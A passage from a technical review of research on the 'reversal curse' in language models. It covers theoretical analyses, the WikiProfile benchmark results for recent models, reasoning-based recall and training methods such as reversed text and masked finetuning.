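One of them is the model with scores xᵀΘy, here with random embeddings that stay fixed. The training data pairs authors with books. Every pair but one appears in both orders, which gives the model examples of reversal to learn from, and the remaining pair appears only as author then book. Let ℒ be the loss on the training data and ℒ_rev the loss on predicting that last author from the book. The theorem says that, with high probability and given enough embedding dimensions,

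$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rev}}(\Theta_t)}{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rev}}(\Theta_0)} \;\geq\; \left(\frac{\mathcal{L}(\Theta_t)}{\mathcal{L}(\Theta_0)}\right)^{\epsilon}$$

at every time t during training. More dimensions allow a smaller ε. If ε is 0.01, for example, then even when the training loss has fallen to a thousandth of its starting value, the reverse loss is still at least 93 per cent of its own. The random embeddings are nearly orthogonal when there are many dimensions, which keeps the lesson about one pair away from the others and also away from the pair's own reverse. The proof asks for a very large number of dimensions, but in experiments Zhu and colleagues needed only about as many as the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

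The result also holds when training starts from a pretrained model, as long as the model's initial predictions about the new pairs are close to uniform. In this setting, a model would still fail to reverse a new pair no matter how many reversals it had seen before.

The other model is a transformer with a single layer, trained on three-token sentences of the form "A → B" and "B ← A", where the arrows stand for a relation and its inverse. As training continues, the probability of the right answer approaches 1 for every sentence in the training data. For a reversed sentence missing from the training data, that probability never rises above 1/M, the chance of guessing correctly at random from a vocabulary of M tokens.

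This result depends largely on a simplifying assumption that the last token of the prompt attends only to the tokens before it, not to itself. The last token is the arrow, so the prediction depends only on the name. The transformer then behaves exactly like the four-token table, with one row of scores for each name. It can't learn that ← undoes → from any number of examples, because it makes the same prediction with either arrow. The proof shows how gradient descent leaves the reverse entries unchanged, but it gives little evidence about whether a model that does use the relation could learn to reverse it.

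Zhu and colleagues therefore also trained full transformers similar to GPT-2, with up to 24 layers. They used 200 pairs of names, 140 of them in both orders and 60 in only one. The 24-layer model learned its training sentences almost perfectly, but over ten runs it predicted the missing reversals no better than a uniform guess. When the researchers fed in single names, the scores were large for the trained directions and close to zero for the untrained ones. A model trained from scratch on 340 short sentences has little chance of learning a general rule, so this experiment is most convincing alongside Allen-Zhu and Li's, in which training on inverse questions about 50,000 people didn't help the model answer such questions about anyone else.

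Zhu and colleagues considered forcing the two directions to agree. If the loss treated both orders alike, training on "John is tall" would also make the model more likely to produce "tall is John". A restriction on the weights could instead apply only to particular pairs of relations, such as "parent of" and "child of", but developers would have to find and impose a separate restriction for each of the many relations in a language.

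### The Identity Bridge

A later result suggests that the training data can link the two directions even when no text states the reversed fact. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer transformer that takes a relation as input as well as an entity. The model gives the two tokens equal attention and multiplies the average of their embeddings by a matrix W to get a score for every possible answer. The data contains N people in a set 𝒜, such as Alice, and their N partners in a set ℬ, such as Bob. The relation r₊ leads from each member of 𝒜 to their partner, and r₋ leads back.

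The matrix W has four main blocks, according to whether the input and the answer belong to 𝒜 or ℬ. Forward facts need the block from 𝒜 to ℬ, and reversed facts need the block from ℬ to 𝒜. Zhu and colleagues trained a single matrix directly, but here W is the product of two matrices that are trained separately, so gradient descent doesn't treat the entries of W as independent. Among the matrices that answer the training questions by a fixed margin, long training tends towards one that minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. This norm tends to be small when a few patterns account for the whole matrix.

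Write h for the margin, which is the right answer's score minus a wrong answer's score. Suppose the training data contains only forward facts, N is at least 2, and the minimisation has a single solution W⁺. The theorem then states that

$$h_{[b,\,r_-],\,a}(W^{+}) = 0 \quad \text{for every } b \in \mathcal{B} \text{ and every wrong answer } a \in \mathcal{A}$$

When asked who Bob's wife is, the model gives Alice exactly the same score as every other woman in the data, because the block from ℬ to 𝒜 is zero.

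As a remedy, Ma and colleagues add sentences that map each entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". They call these the identity bridge. The sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, but they change which matrix is cheapest. With the bridge in the training data, and again assuming a single solution W*, the theorem gives

$$h_{[b,\,r_-],\,a}(W^{*}) > 0 \quad \text{for every wrong answer } a \in \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{B}$$

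so the right answer scores highest for every reversed question.

A two-by-two case shows the reason. Let the columns stand for the inputs Alice and Bob, the rows for the answers Alice and Bob, and let g be the reverse entry, the score for Alice given Bob. Training on the forward fact requires a 1 in the lower left, and the bridge requires a 1 in each diagonal position:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & g \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \text{ has norm } 1+|g|, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & g \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \text{ has norm } \sqrt{3+g^2+2\,|1-g|}$$

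Without the bridge, any nonzero value of g increases the matrix's norm, so g stays at zero. With the bridge, filling in the reverse entry lowers the norm from about 2.24 (at g = 0) to exactly 2 (at g = 1), because the matrix then repeats a single pattern.

That matrix also treats Alice and Bob alike, so something else has to make the model answer "Alice" instead of "Bob". Ma and colleagues get this by assuming that the embedding of r₋ is exactly the negative of the embedding of r₊, so if "husband" shifts the scores towards ℬ, "wife" shifts them towards 𝒜. They justify the assumption with the old observation that relations between words often correspond to directions in embedding space, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman" giving roughly "queen". Under this assumption, the model already has the inverse relation before training begins, so the theorem explains how a model could apply a known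 inverse to new facts, but not how it would learn the inverse.

A one-layer transformer trained on ten pairs behaved as the theorems predict, with and without the bridge. A pretrained model was harder to fix. Ma and colleagues finetuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100 randomly matched couples, and with the plain bridge sentences it never learned to reverse. It often learned a shortcut instead, answering that Bob's wife was Bob about 60 per cent of the time. The method worked only after they reworded the sentences:

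- "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", repeated six times
- "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice"
- "The name of Bob is Bob"

The rewording gives "Alice's husband" and "Bob" the name Bob in common. The model also learns that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, so it can infer that Bob's wife is Alice. Ma and colleagues prove that, in their one-layer model, this is equivalent to a more familiar generalisation, in which a model learns that one person lives in Japan and speaks Japanese, then infers that another resident of Japan speaks Japanese too.

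Training with these sentences raised accuracy on questions such as "The wife of Bob is?" to about 50 per cent, compared with zero after training on forward facts alone. A parallel test with parents and children gave similar results. No training sentence puts Bob before Alice, so the model generalised to an order it had not seen. But whoever writes "The wife of Alice's husband" must already know that "wife" is the inverse of "husband", and must write such a sentence for every couple.

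The result was also sensitive to name length and weight decay. Accuracy was close to 100 per cent when the names were single-token numbers, but about 10 per cent when they were three tokens long. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each step and favours matrices with a small nuclear norm. Accuracy was 12 per cent at a weight decay of 0.15, peaked at 55 per cent at 0.30, and fell to 33 per cent at 0.45. The theory gives a reason for the rise but not for the later fall.

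### Testing the explanation

If training on "A then B" doesn't strengthen the association from B to A, the right answer to a reversed question should be no more likely after training than any comparable wrong answer. Berglund and colleagues found this in GPT-3.

Models often generalise between paraphrases such as "Tom Cruise's mother is" and "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" The table, taken literally, can't explain this, because the two prompts would have separate rows and training on one wouldn't help with the other. The key-value account explains both this generalisation and the failure on the reversed question. The two forward prompts contain the name Tom Cruise and can produce similar keys, while the reversed question contains only his mother's name.

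*Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025; not the group that analysed training dynamics) describes the same difference in terms of labelled examples. Each token in a training text is the label for the text before it. "Elon Musk was raised in" and "Where did Elon Musk grow up?" share the label "South Africa", so learning one can help with the other. When the researchers trained a small Qwen model on invented biographies, its accuracy on questions rose together with its accuracy on the biographies, and training on paraphrased biographies raised its question accuracy much further. The reversed question describes the person and has the name as its label, and a biography that begins with the name contains no such example.

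The theory also predicts that a model that learns "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" from separate texts won't go directly from A to C. Training strengthens the entries for the two steps but not the one for the shortcut. Zhu, Huang and colleagues prove this for their one-layer model, under some further assumptions. Writing out the intermediate step avoids the problem, because each prediction then follows a link that training has strengthened. On this view, reversal and chaining both fail because training strengthens only the predictions that the text contains.

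The proofs cover only single-layer models with fixed or nearly orthogonal embeddings, in which every name is one token and every fact is two or three. In a large pretrained model, names span several tokens, attention patterns are learned, and many layers can transform a representation before the model uses it. Accuracy fell steeply for longer names in the Identity Bridge experiment, which shows that these differences matter. They also leave room for other explanations, such as a conjecture cited by Ma and colleagues that models represent the same concept inconsistently in different roles.

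The proofs also do not rule out reversal under next-token prediction. A training step on "A then B" would help with the reverse if both predictions depended on some of the same weights in the same way. In the four-token table, if W[A,B] and W[B,A] were a single weight, and likewise for every other pair, the same training step would raise the probability of A after B from 0.25 to about 0.41. Sharing weights for every sentence would also turn "John is tall" into "tall is John", but a model could in principle learn to share them only between relations that are inverses.

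Berglund and colleagues leave open the possibility that a model trained on many facts in both orders might come to store new ones symmetrically, so that an update in one direction also strengthened the other. The Identity Bridge shows on a small scale that gradient descent can produce this layout when the data favors it. In experiments so far, training on examples in both orders has not been enough to produce symmetric storage.

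## When a fact is stored but a reversed question cannot reach it

When a deployed model fails to name the band that a bassist founded, it may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it but be unable to produce it when asked that way. An ordinary accuracy score counts both as errors. Calderon and colleagues built a test that distinguishes the two cases and ran it on 13 models from Google and OpenAI, including some of the strongest available when the study appeared in early 2026.

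### Encoding, recall and recognition

The test, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Love and Money comes first in the article, so a forward question asks for the bassist and a reverse question asks for the band.

| What the questions test | Number | Example |
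|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 2 | The article's opening, cut off just before "Bobby Paterson", for the model to continue |
| Forward recall | 2 | Which bassist formed Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again? |
| Reverse recall | 2 | Which band did Bobby Paterson form with three former members of Friends Again? |
| Recognition | 4 | The four recall questions again, each with four possible answers |

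The second encoding question has the same opening but ends by asking for the bassist, because chat models don't always continue a text as expected. Each pair of recall questions has one version close to the article's wording and one in conversational English.

A model answers every question eight times, and a second model marks the answers. If c answers to question q are correct and i are incorrect, the question's score is

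$$g(q) = \frac{c}{c+i}$$

which leaves out answers too vague to mark. Write E for a fact's two encoding questions and Q for its four recall questions. The criteria are then

$$\text{encodes: } \exists\, q \in E,\; g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{knows: } \forall\, q \in Q,\; g(q) > 0.5$$

Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model usually gets at least one encoding question right, and as known only if it usually gets all four recall questions right. The criterion for knowledge is stricter because knowledge shouldn't depend on how someone asks, whereas one success in a helpful setting is enough to show that the fact is in the weights. They tested recall with and without thinking, which is reasoning the model writes out before its answer. They never allowed thinking on the encoding questions, because a model might then work out a fact it had not stored.

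Both encoding questions test the forward direction. A model passes by identifying the bassist when given the band and a paragraph of context, so passing doesn't show whether its weights also store a link from the bassist to the band.

The table gives results for seven of the models, as percentages of all facts.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
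| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.4 | 87.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5 | 66.6 | 79.6 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.8 | 84.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 66.1 | 76.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.8 | 43.8 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.8 | 45.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded nearly all the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26 and 34 per cent of the facts, respectively, even though they had encoded them. With thinking, they still missed 11 and 12 per cent. Size helped more with storing facts than with recalling them. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85 to 23 per cent, while the share encoded but not recalled, even with thinking, rose from 13 to 32 per cent.

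### Reversed questions in recent models

With thinking turned off, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded when asked in the forward direction and 74 per cent when asked in reverse. All of the 13 models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse in reverse. For 40 to 50 per cent of the facts that the larger models did not know, they failed only on the reverse questions, and for another 15 to 30 per cent they failed in both directions.

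Rewording, by contrast, made no detectable difference. Calderon and colleagues compared the formal and conversational versions in 104 statistical tests, and none showed a significant effect after correction for the number of tests.

The gap remained when the researchers included every fact, not only the encoded ones, and when they compared questions with the same type of answer, such as a person or a place. They included every fact because the encoding questions have the same answers as the forward ones, so counting only encoded facts might favour the forward direction.

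The test may also make reversal look easier than it is, because the researchers often had to add a clue so that a reverse question had only one right answer. The Italian film *There's Still Tomorrow* premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, but so did other films, so the reverse question asks which film *directed by Paola Cortellesi* premiered there. A model that associates Cortellesi with the film could answer this without any link from the festival to the film.

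### What multiple choice measures

When the right answer appeared among four options, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on forward ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that models have the association in both directions and fail only to produce it, so they call the reversal curse "a recall problem."

A model with only the forward association could also pass this test. If "Love and Money" is among the options, the model can recall who formed the band and compare that name with the one in the question. It doesn't need a link from Paterson to the band, because the band is already listed.

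An experiment with invented people supports this reading. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, finetuned six open chat models on the names and descriptions from the original reversal experiments, then tested them with multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The table gives the range of percentage scores across the six models. Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions.

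| Order in training | Asked for | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | Description | 91.5–97.4 | 65.3–74.7 |
| Name, then description | Name | 0.3–3.9 | 64.8–78.3 |
| Description, then name | Name | 84.6–94.2 | 22.3–31.4 |
| Description, then name | Description | 4.9–11.1 | 24.2–28.2 |

For people whose names came first in training, the models could hardly ever produce a name from its description but usually picked it from four options. This is an extreme form of the WikiProfile pattern. For people whose descriptions came first, the models' choices were close to guessing, even on questions they answered correctly without options. If the pattern came from an association that worked in both directions, the models should have chosen equally well for both groups.

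Lin and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to start recall from names. When asked to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option, the models began the fact with a name in at least 70 per cent of cases. One model had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is called Uriah Hawthorne. Given that description and four names, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed the piece and chose him. Training had linked the description to Hawthorne, but the model started from the names, and it had learned nothing in that direction. Chat models without this finetuning also began with the name more than 90 per cent of the time when tested on real celebrities.

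Multiple-choice scores stayed near chance even when training on the description-first facts ran for 20 passes instead of three. They also stayed near chance after practice on multiple-choice questions about other people.

Lin and colleagues take models' success on name-first facts as evidence that they understand that the person and the description are the same. The failure on description-first facts suggests only that a model can recognise the answer to a reversed question when it can recall the matching fact from one of the options. WikiProfile's reverse questions are well suited to this because their answers come first in the source text and are often the article's title, which may be why so many models did better on them in multiple choice. Coda-Forno and colleagues also found little sign of a single shared association inside models that could reverse facts. Those models' internal states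 looked more like separate entries for the two directions.

### How reasoning reaches a reversed answer

Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It raised GPT-5's score by 12 points on forward questions and 19 on reverse questions, which narrowed the gap from nine points to two. Models trained to think recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall without thinking, compared with fewer than 20 per cent of the facts they had not encoded. Most of the gain therefore seems to depend on information already in the weights.

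When models trained to think did so, they also got nearly all eight answers right on more questions. This suggests that thinking did more than make the answers more varied, which would have made at least one more likely to be right. Gemma 3 models, which Calderon and colleagues only prompted to reason step by step, gave at least one right answer more often but were consistently right less often.

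A model can use forward associations to answer a reversed question. Suppose someone asks which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and the model has learned this only from texts that name Oasis first. It could proceed as follows:

1. It recalls something about the Boardwalk that narrows the search, such as that it was a club in Manchester.
2. It lists bands from Manchester, including Oasis.
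3. For each band, it recalls where the band first played.
4. It answers "Oasis" when the recalled place matches the one in the question.

The model lists candidate bands and then chooses among them, so no step requires a link from the first gig at the Boardwalk to Oasis.

In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) finetuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on facts about invented people whose names always came before their descriptions. They then showed it examples of useful reasoning and trained it further with a reward for correct answers. The model generated possible names and checked each against the description, but did not learn to reverse the facts themselves. Its accuracy rose well above chance but stayed well below what the same model achieved with all the facts in its prompt.

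The method worked better for conclusions that the model could reach through other facts. For example, it can infer that dogs are warm-blooded from "dogs are a type of mammal" and "mammals are warm-blooded" by recalling each fact in its trained order. On some such questions, thinking did about as well as having the facts in the prompt. It also helped with a separate set of facts that were not in the reasoning practice, so the model had learned a way of searching its memory and not just a set of answers.

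Generating candidates and checking each one fails if the model never generates the right one. Chaudhry and colleagues had to train their model separately to output random names from the dataset so that it might propose them. The same problem can arise with real names. GPT-4 identified Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son using a list of celebrities, but a model asked to name the child of a woman with no famous relatives has almost nothing to narrow the search.

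The check can also fail, because the model must correctly recall the forward fact about each candidate. Chaudhry and colleagues found this self-checking unreliable. In the Xavier Pendleton example, the model invented the fact it was supposed to check.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, measured how much such errors matter in ordinary factual questions. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer each question 100 times with reasoning and used web searches to check the facts in that reasoning. On one set of questions, 41.4 per cent of final answers were right when all the checkable facts were true, compared with 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. On another set, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent. Hard questions probably produce more false facts and more wrong answers, which would exaggerate the difference, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers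 compared answers to the same question.

Extra text can improve recall even when it doesn't list or check candidates. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length, accuracy was still higher than with no reasoning, rising from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on the first set and from 45.7 to 55.4 on the second. The extra text apparently gives the model more computation for finding an answer. Related facts also help. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model was wrong without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. When the researchers removed the statement that gave the answer and put the other facts in the prompt, the model answered correctly with reasoning turned off.

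GPT-5's improvement on reverse questions could therefore have several causes. The scores alone don't show how often the model tested candidates in the forward direction and how often thinking helped it use a reverse association it had already stored.

### The same fact through a different request

A model can also fail to recall a fact when the order stays the same. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) studied request forms, the wordings or layouts used to ask for a fact. A model that has learned "The capital of X is Y" may complete "The capital of X is" but fail on a list entry, "- Capital of X:".

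They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, in two stages to find out whether such a model has learned the fact poorly or just can't respond to the request. In the first stage, both copies learned the capitals of 1,000 invented countries. One copy saw them only as statements. The other also saw them as questions, lines of dialogue, commands, and labels ("Capital of A: B"). In the second stage, both copies received the same training on 1,000 new countries, with every fact written as a statement and repeated about 11 times. The table shows the percentage of 300 new countries for which each copy then gave the right capital, averaged over eight runs.

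| Request | Statements only in stage one | Five forms in stage one |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5 | 80.1 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |

Both copies had learned the new facts equally well in the form used to teach them, so the 97.7-point difference on the list form must come from the first stage, before either copy had seen these countries. Even with four times as many training steps on the statements in the second stage, the statement-only copy still scored zero on the list form.

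The practice didn't have to involve capitals, or even true answers. Models averaged 94.4 per cent on the last two forms in the table after practice with currencies, and 68.1 per cent after practice in which every country was paired with another country's capital. They mostly carried over a way of responding to a kind of request.

It didn't carry over far, though. The list form was new to both copies, but it differs from one practised form only by a dash at the start. "X's capital is" and "X capital:" share no pair of neighbouring tokens with any practised form, and they improved much less. The last few words before the answer mattered most. Changing the ending of the list entry from a colon to "is" raised the statement-only copy's score from zero to 94.8 per cent.

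### Swapping the state before the answer

Because the ending mattered so much, Jang and colleagues looked at the model's hidden state at the last position of the prompt, the vector from which the model computes its answer. They gave the statement-only copy the prompt "The capital of X is" and recorded this vector at an early layer. Then they gave it the list entry for the same country and replaced the vector that entry produced with the recorded one. Accuracy on the list form rose from 0 to 96.3 per cent. The opposite swap, with the list form's vector put into the statement prompt, lowered accuracy from 99.7 to 2.3 per cent.

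The swap seems to put the model into a state in which it can use the country's name to look up the capital, rather than supplying the capital itself. Vectors that can't have supplied the right capital worked almost as well as the original one. A vector from a prompt about a different country reached 95.1 per cent, and one from a question about a currency reached 94.6. A random vector of the same size scored zero, and so did replacing the vector at the country's name instead of at the end of the prompt. Part of the effect came from the word "is", since a vector from "The weather today is" reached 73.4 per cent.

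The same state matters during training. In another experiment, Jang and colleagues left the training sentences unchanged but shifted the hidden state before each capital towards the states that other request forms produce. They then tested the model without any shift. On "The capital of X:", a form they had not used to compute the shift, its accuracy was 94.3 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent after ordinary training and 10.0 per cent after training with random shifts.

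These are small models, with 0.4 to 1.5 billion weights, trained on invented facts with very short answers. How much a model needs the practice also depends on its pretraining. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 60.3 per cent on the list form after training only on statements, probably because it could already handle such lists. Large chat models have been trained on far more kinds of request, which would explain why rewording made no detectable difference on WikiProfile while these small models failed completely because of a colon.

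These experiments also don't test reversal, because every prompt gives the country and asks for the capital. The swap can only help the model use the name it is given. If the prompt gave the capital and asked for the country, the model would need an association that starts from the capital, and the training statements might never have created one. Earlier practice also seems to help less with reversed questions than with changes in layout. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, practice on one set of countries carried over to new countries, but in Allen-Zhu and Li's, practice with inverse questions did not carry over to new people.

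### Why the original result still holds

After GPT-3 learned new facts in one order, it was no more likely to give the correct answer to a reversed question than a random name from the training set. GPT-5 scored 74 per cent on reverse questions, but the two results come from different data and different tests.

WikiProfile takes a fact's direction from a single article, but other web pages may name Bobby Paterson before his band. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used synthetic data to control which orders appeared in training, and found that forward and reverse accuracy became nearly identical when both were included. GPT-5 may have learned many WikiProfile facts from text in both orders.

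Repetition probably matters mainly because it brings variety. GPT-3 was trained on 30 paraphrases of each fact, but all in the same order. Facts from popular Wikipedia pages are likely to appear in many documents, written by different people in different orders. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5 per cent from the least-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6 per cent of the encoded facts in the first group and 63.3 per cent in the second. More varied orders could account for part of that gap, but so could more varied forms of request or more training on the same facts. Page views are also only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training data.

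The tests also differ in what they require. The GPT-3 test did not include answer options, extra clues or reasoning, each of which gives a model another way to reach the answer from forward associations. Lin and colleagues' results are the most useful comparison, because they used the same invented people. Their models almost never produced the name from a description, but picked it from four options about 70 per cent of the time, although no training text had put the description before the name. A model can therefore be good at recognising the name even when its probabilities show no trace of the reverse association.

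Lin and colleagues' experiment also removes a possible objection to the GPT-3 result. The original finetuning trained GPT-3 to predict only the second part of each sentence, so it never practised producing the names in the name-first group. Lin and colleagues trained their models to predict the whole sentence, including the names, and the models' answers to reversed open questions still scored no more than 3.9 per cent.

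Calling the reversal curse a recall problem can therefore mean two things. GPT-5 may have a link from Bobby Paterson to Love and Money that the question fails to activate, as in Jang and colleagues' experiments. Or it may have only the link from the band to the bassist, so that it can name the band only by thinking of it some other way and then checking that Paterson was its bassist. WikiProfile would classify both as encoded facts that the model can't recall, because its encoding questions are all in the forward direction. Calderon and colleagues left out reverse encoding questions because the surrounding text tended to give the answer away. To tell the two cases apart, researchers could have the model complete passages without thinking first. Each passage would name the bassist and stop just before the first mention of the band.

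## Training methods that restore the reverse direction, and what they store

If a model has no association from Bobby Paterson to his band, further training can add one. Some methods change the training data so that the answer to a reversed question comes after its clue. Others change the training objective so that the model must predict earlier words from later ones. The table shows what each method does with the sentence "Tom Cruise is the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer". A slash marks the end of a segment, and a blank stands for a hidden word.

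| Method | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Tom Cruise is the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer | Each next word |
| Word-by-word reversal | Pfeiffer Lee Mary of son the is Cruise Tom | Each next word |
| Reversal with names kept whole | Mary Lee Pfeiffer of son the is Tom Cruise | Each next word |
| Reversal in random segments | of Mary Lee Pfeiffer / the son / Cruise is / Tom | Each next word |
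| Shuffled phrases | is the son of / Mary Lee Pfeiffer / Tom Cruise | Each next word |
| Added inference | Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the mother of Tom Cruise | Each next word |
| Masked finetuning | \_\_ \_\_ is the \_\_ of Mary Lee Pfeiffer, then the full sentence | Each next word of the full sentence |
| Masked diffusion | \_\_ \_\_ is the \_\_ of Mary Lee Pfeiffer | The hidden words |

### Reversed text

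Two groups proposed rearranging the training text in 2024. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once as written and once backwards (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024). The model still predicts from left to right, but in the backwards copy it reads "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" first and then has to predict "Tom Cruise". The copy doesn't state the inverse relation. Golovneva and colleagues compared it to a second language and expected knowledge to carry over from it to ordinary English, as it does between natural languages.

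The way the text was split made a large difference. In one test, the training data paired made-up names. Every pair appeared in one order, and half also appeared in the other. The model then had to supply the missing reversals. The table shows its accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Word-by-word reversal | 95.8 | 16.9 | 2.0 |
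| Random segments of up to two words | 100.0 | 98.4 | 22.7 |
| Random segments of up to five words | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Names kept whole | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Word-by-word reversal teaches the model to produce "Cruise Tom", which it then has to turn back into "Tom Cruise", and this gets harder as names get longer.

Golovneva and colleagues also repeated Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with invented biographies. Training on reversed text restored little beyond the predictions that the text contained. Given all six facts about a person, a model trained on reversed text with names kept whole gave the right full name 99 per cent of the time, compared with zero after ordinary training. Given only the birth date, it scored zero. In a backwards biography the name comes after all the attributes, so the model had learned to predict it from all of them together. It could give a surname on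 its own only 0.3 per cent of the time, because it had only produced surnames after first names. A model trained on text reversed word by word scored 99.3 per cent for surnames and zero for full names.

Reversed finetuning improved Llama-2 7B's accuracy at naming the invented people from the original reversal experiments when given their descriptions. Accuracy rose from zero to 89.7 per cent when the reversal kept names whole, and to 99 per cent when it kept random segments whole. Producing a description from a name was harder with names kept whole, because that method does not also preserve the word order of descriptions. Accuracy on this task rose only from 4 to 6 per cent with that method, but reached 70 per cent with random segments.

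The gains were much smaller when Golovneva and colleagues used the method in pretraining. They trained one model with 1.4 billion weights on two trillion tokens of ordinary text, and others on one trillion tokens in each direction, which took the same amount of computation. When asked for the child of a celebrity's parent, the ordinary model was right 0.9 per cent of the time on the first try and 3.9 per cent with ten tries. The best model trained in both directions was right 3.6 per cent of the time on the first try and 10.4 per cent with ten. The researchers kept names whole in only 5 per cent of that model's reversed text, because finding the names in so much text takes a lot of computation.

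Whether reversal training helps or hurts general performance depends on whether a developer is short of text or of computing power. On nine standard benchmarks, the ordinary model averaged 49.4 per cent and the model trained on text reversed in random segments averaged 48.8. A model trained on one trillion tokens of ordinary text alone averaged 47.5. A developer with plenty of text would therefore do slightly better to train on more of it, while one who has run out would benefit from adding reversed copies.

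### Shuffled phrases and written-out inferences

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training*, first tested whether models fail because of word order or because they don't know the inverse relation. "A's father is B" and "A is B's child" use opposite relations, but both put the child first. They trained one copy of Llama-7B on each wording, using 1,513 real celebrities and their parents. Both copies could usually name the parent when given the child, scoring 63 to almost 100 per cent depending on the question. Neither reached 10 per cent when given the parent, even on questions that used the same relation word as the training text. The models therefore failed because of the order of the names, and the choice between "father" and "child" made little difference.

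Their remedy uses a second language model, Vicuna-13B, to cut each sentence into phrases. Training then presents the phrases in original, reversed or shuffled order, with equal probability. With this method, the copy trained on "A's father is B" answered about 95 per cent of questions that gave the parent and asked for the child. On a set of question-and-answer pairs, reverse accuracy rose from 3 to 87 per cent, though forward accuracy fell from 100 to 90. Cutting the text into fixed-length pieces instead gave at most 52 per cent on the same reverse test.

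Each sentence appears in only one order at a time, so this method needs no extra training steps. But a model with 13 billion weights has to process the whole training set first. That is practical for a few thousand sentences, but would take a great deal of compute for the trillions of tokens in pretraining.

Both methods train on text that isn't grammatical English. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) proposes a method that avoids this. Models can usually reverse a fact that is in the prompt, so the method has a model draw inferences from the training texts in context, then adds those inferences to the finetuning data. The new sentence about Mary Lee Pfeiffer, for example, puts her first and states the inverse relation correctly. The paper reports better generalisation on several datasets built to test it. However, generating the new text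 takes extra compute, and the method can teach only the inferences that the model happens to write.

Paraphrasing the training text helps more with reversal when the paraphrases also change the order of the information. In *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) finetuned models on 94 Wikipedia articles about events in 2025. Llama 3.1 8B scored 28 per cent on reverse questions after training on the articles alone. It scored 40 per cent when ten paraphrases of each article in the same order were added, and 63 per cent when the ten paraphrases also rearranged the information.

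### Training with hidden words

A model can also learn to predict earlier words from later ones if training hides the earlier words. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) suggested early on that training a model to fill in blanks, using the text on both sides, might avoid the reversal curse.

Pan and colleagues applied this idea to ordinary left-to-right models. In their method, masked finetuning, the prompt contains a passage with some words hidden, and the model has to write out the complete passage. If "Tom Cruise" is hidden at the start, the model has to use "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" from the prompt to fill it in. The hidden words change each time, so one passage provides many combinations of clue and answer. When the model is later asked a question, the prompt contains no masked passage.

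The table shows the average percentage of words in the right answer to a reverse question that also appear in the model's answer. The first two columns use the invented people from the original reversal experiments, and the third uses biographies that begin with the person's name.

| Model and training | Name from description | Description from name | Name from three attributes | Wikipedia articles |
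|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, ordinary | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 28.2 |
| Llama 8B, ordinary with same-order paraphrases | 0.4 | 7.1 | 0.1 | 39.6 |
| Llama 8B, reversed text with names kept whole | 12.5 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 42.5 |
| Llama 8B, masked finetuning | 94.9 | 92.3 | 59.8 | 93.0 |
| LLaDA 8B, masked diffusion | 91.3 | 79.0 | 69.6 | 77.8 |

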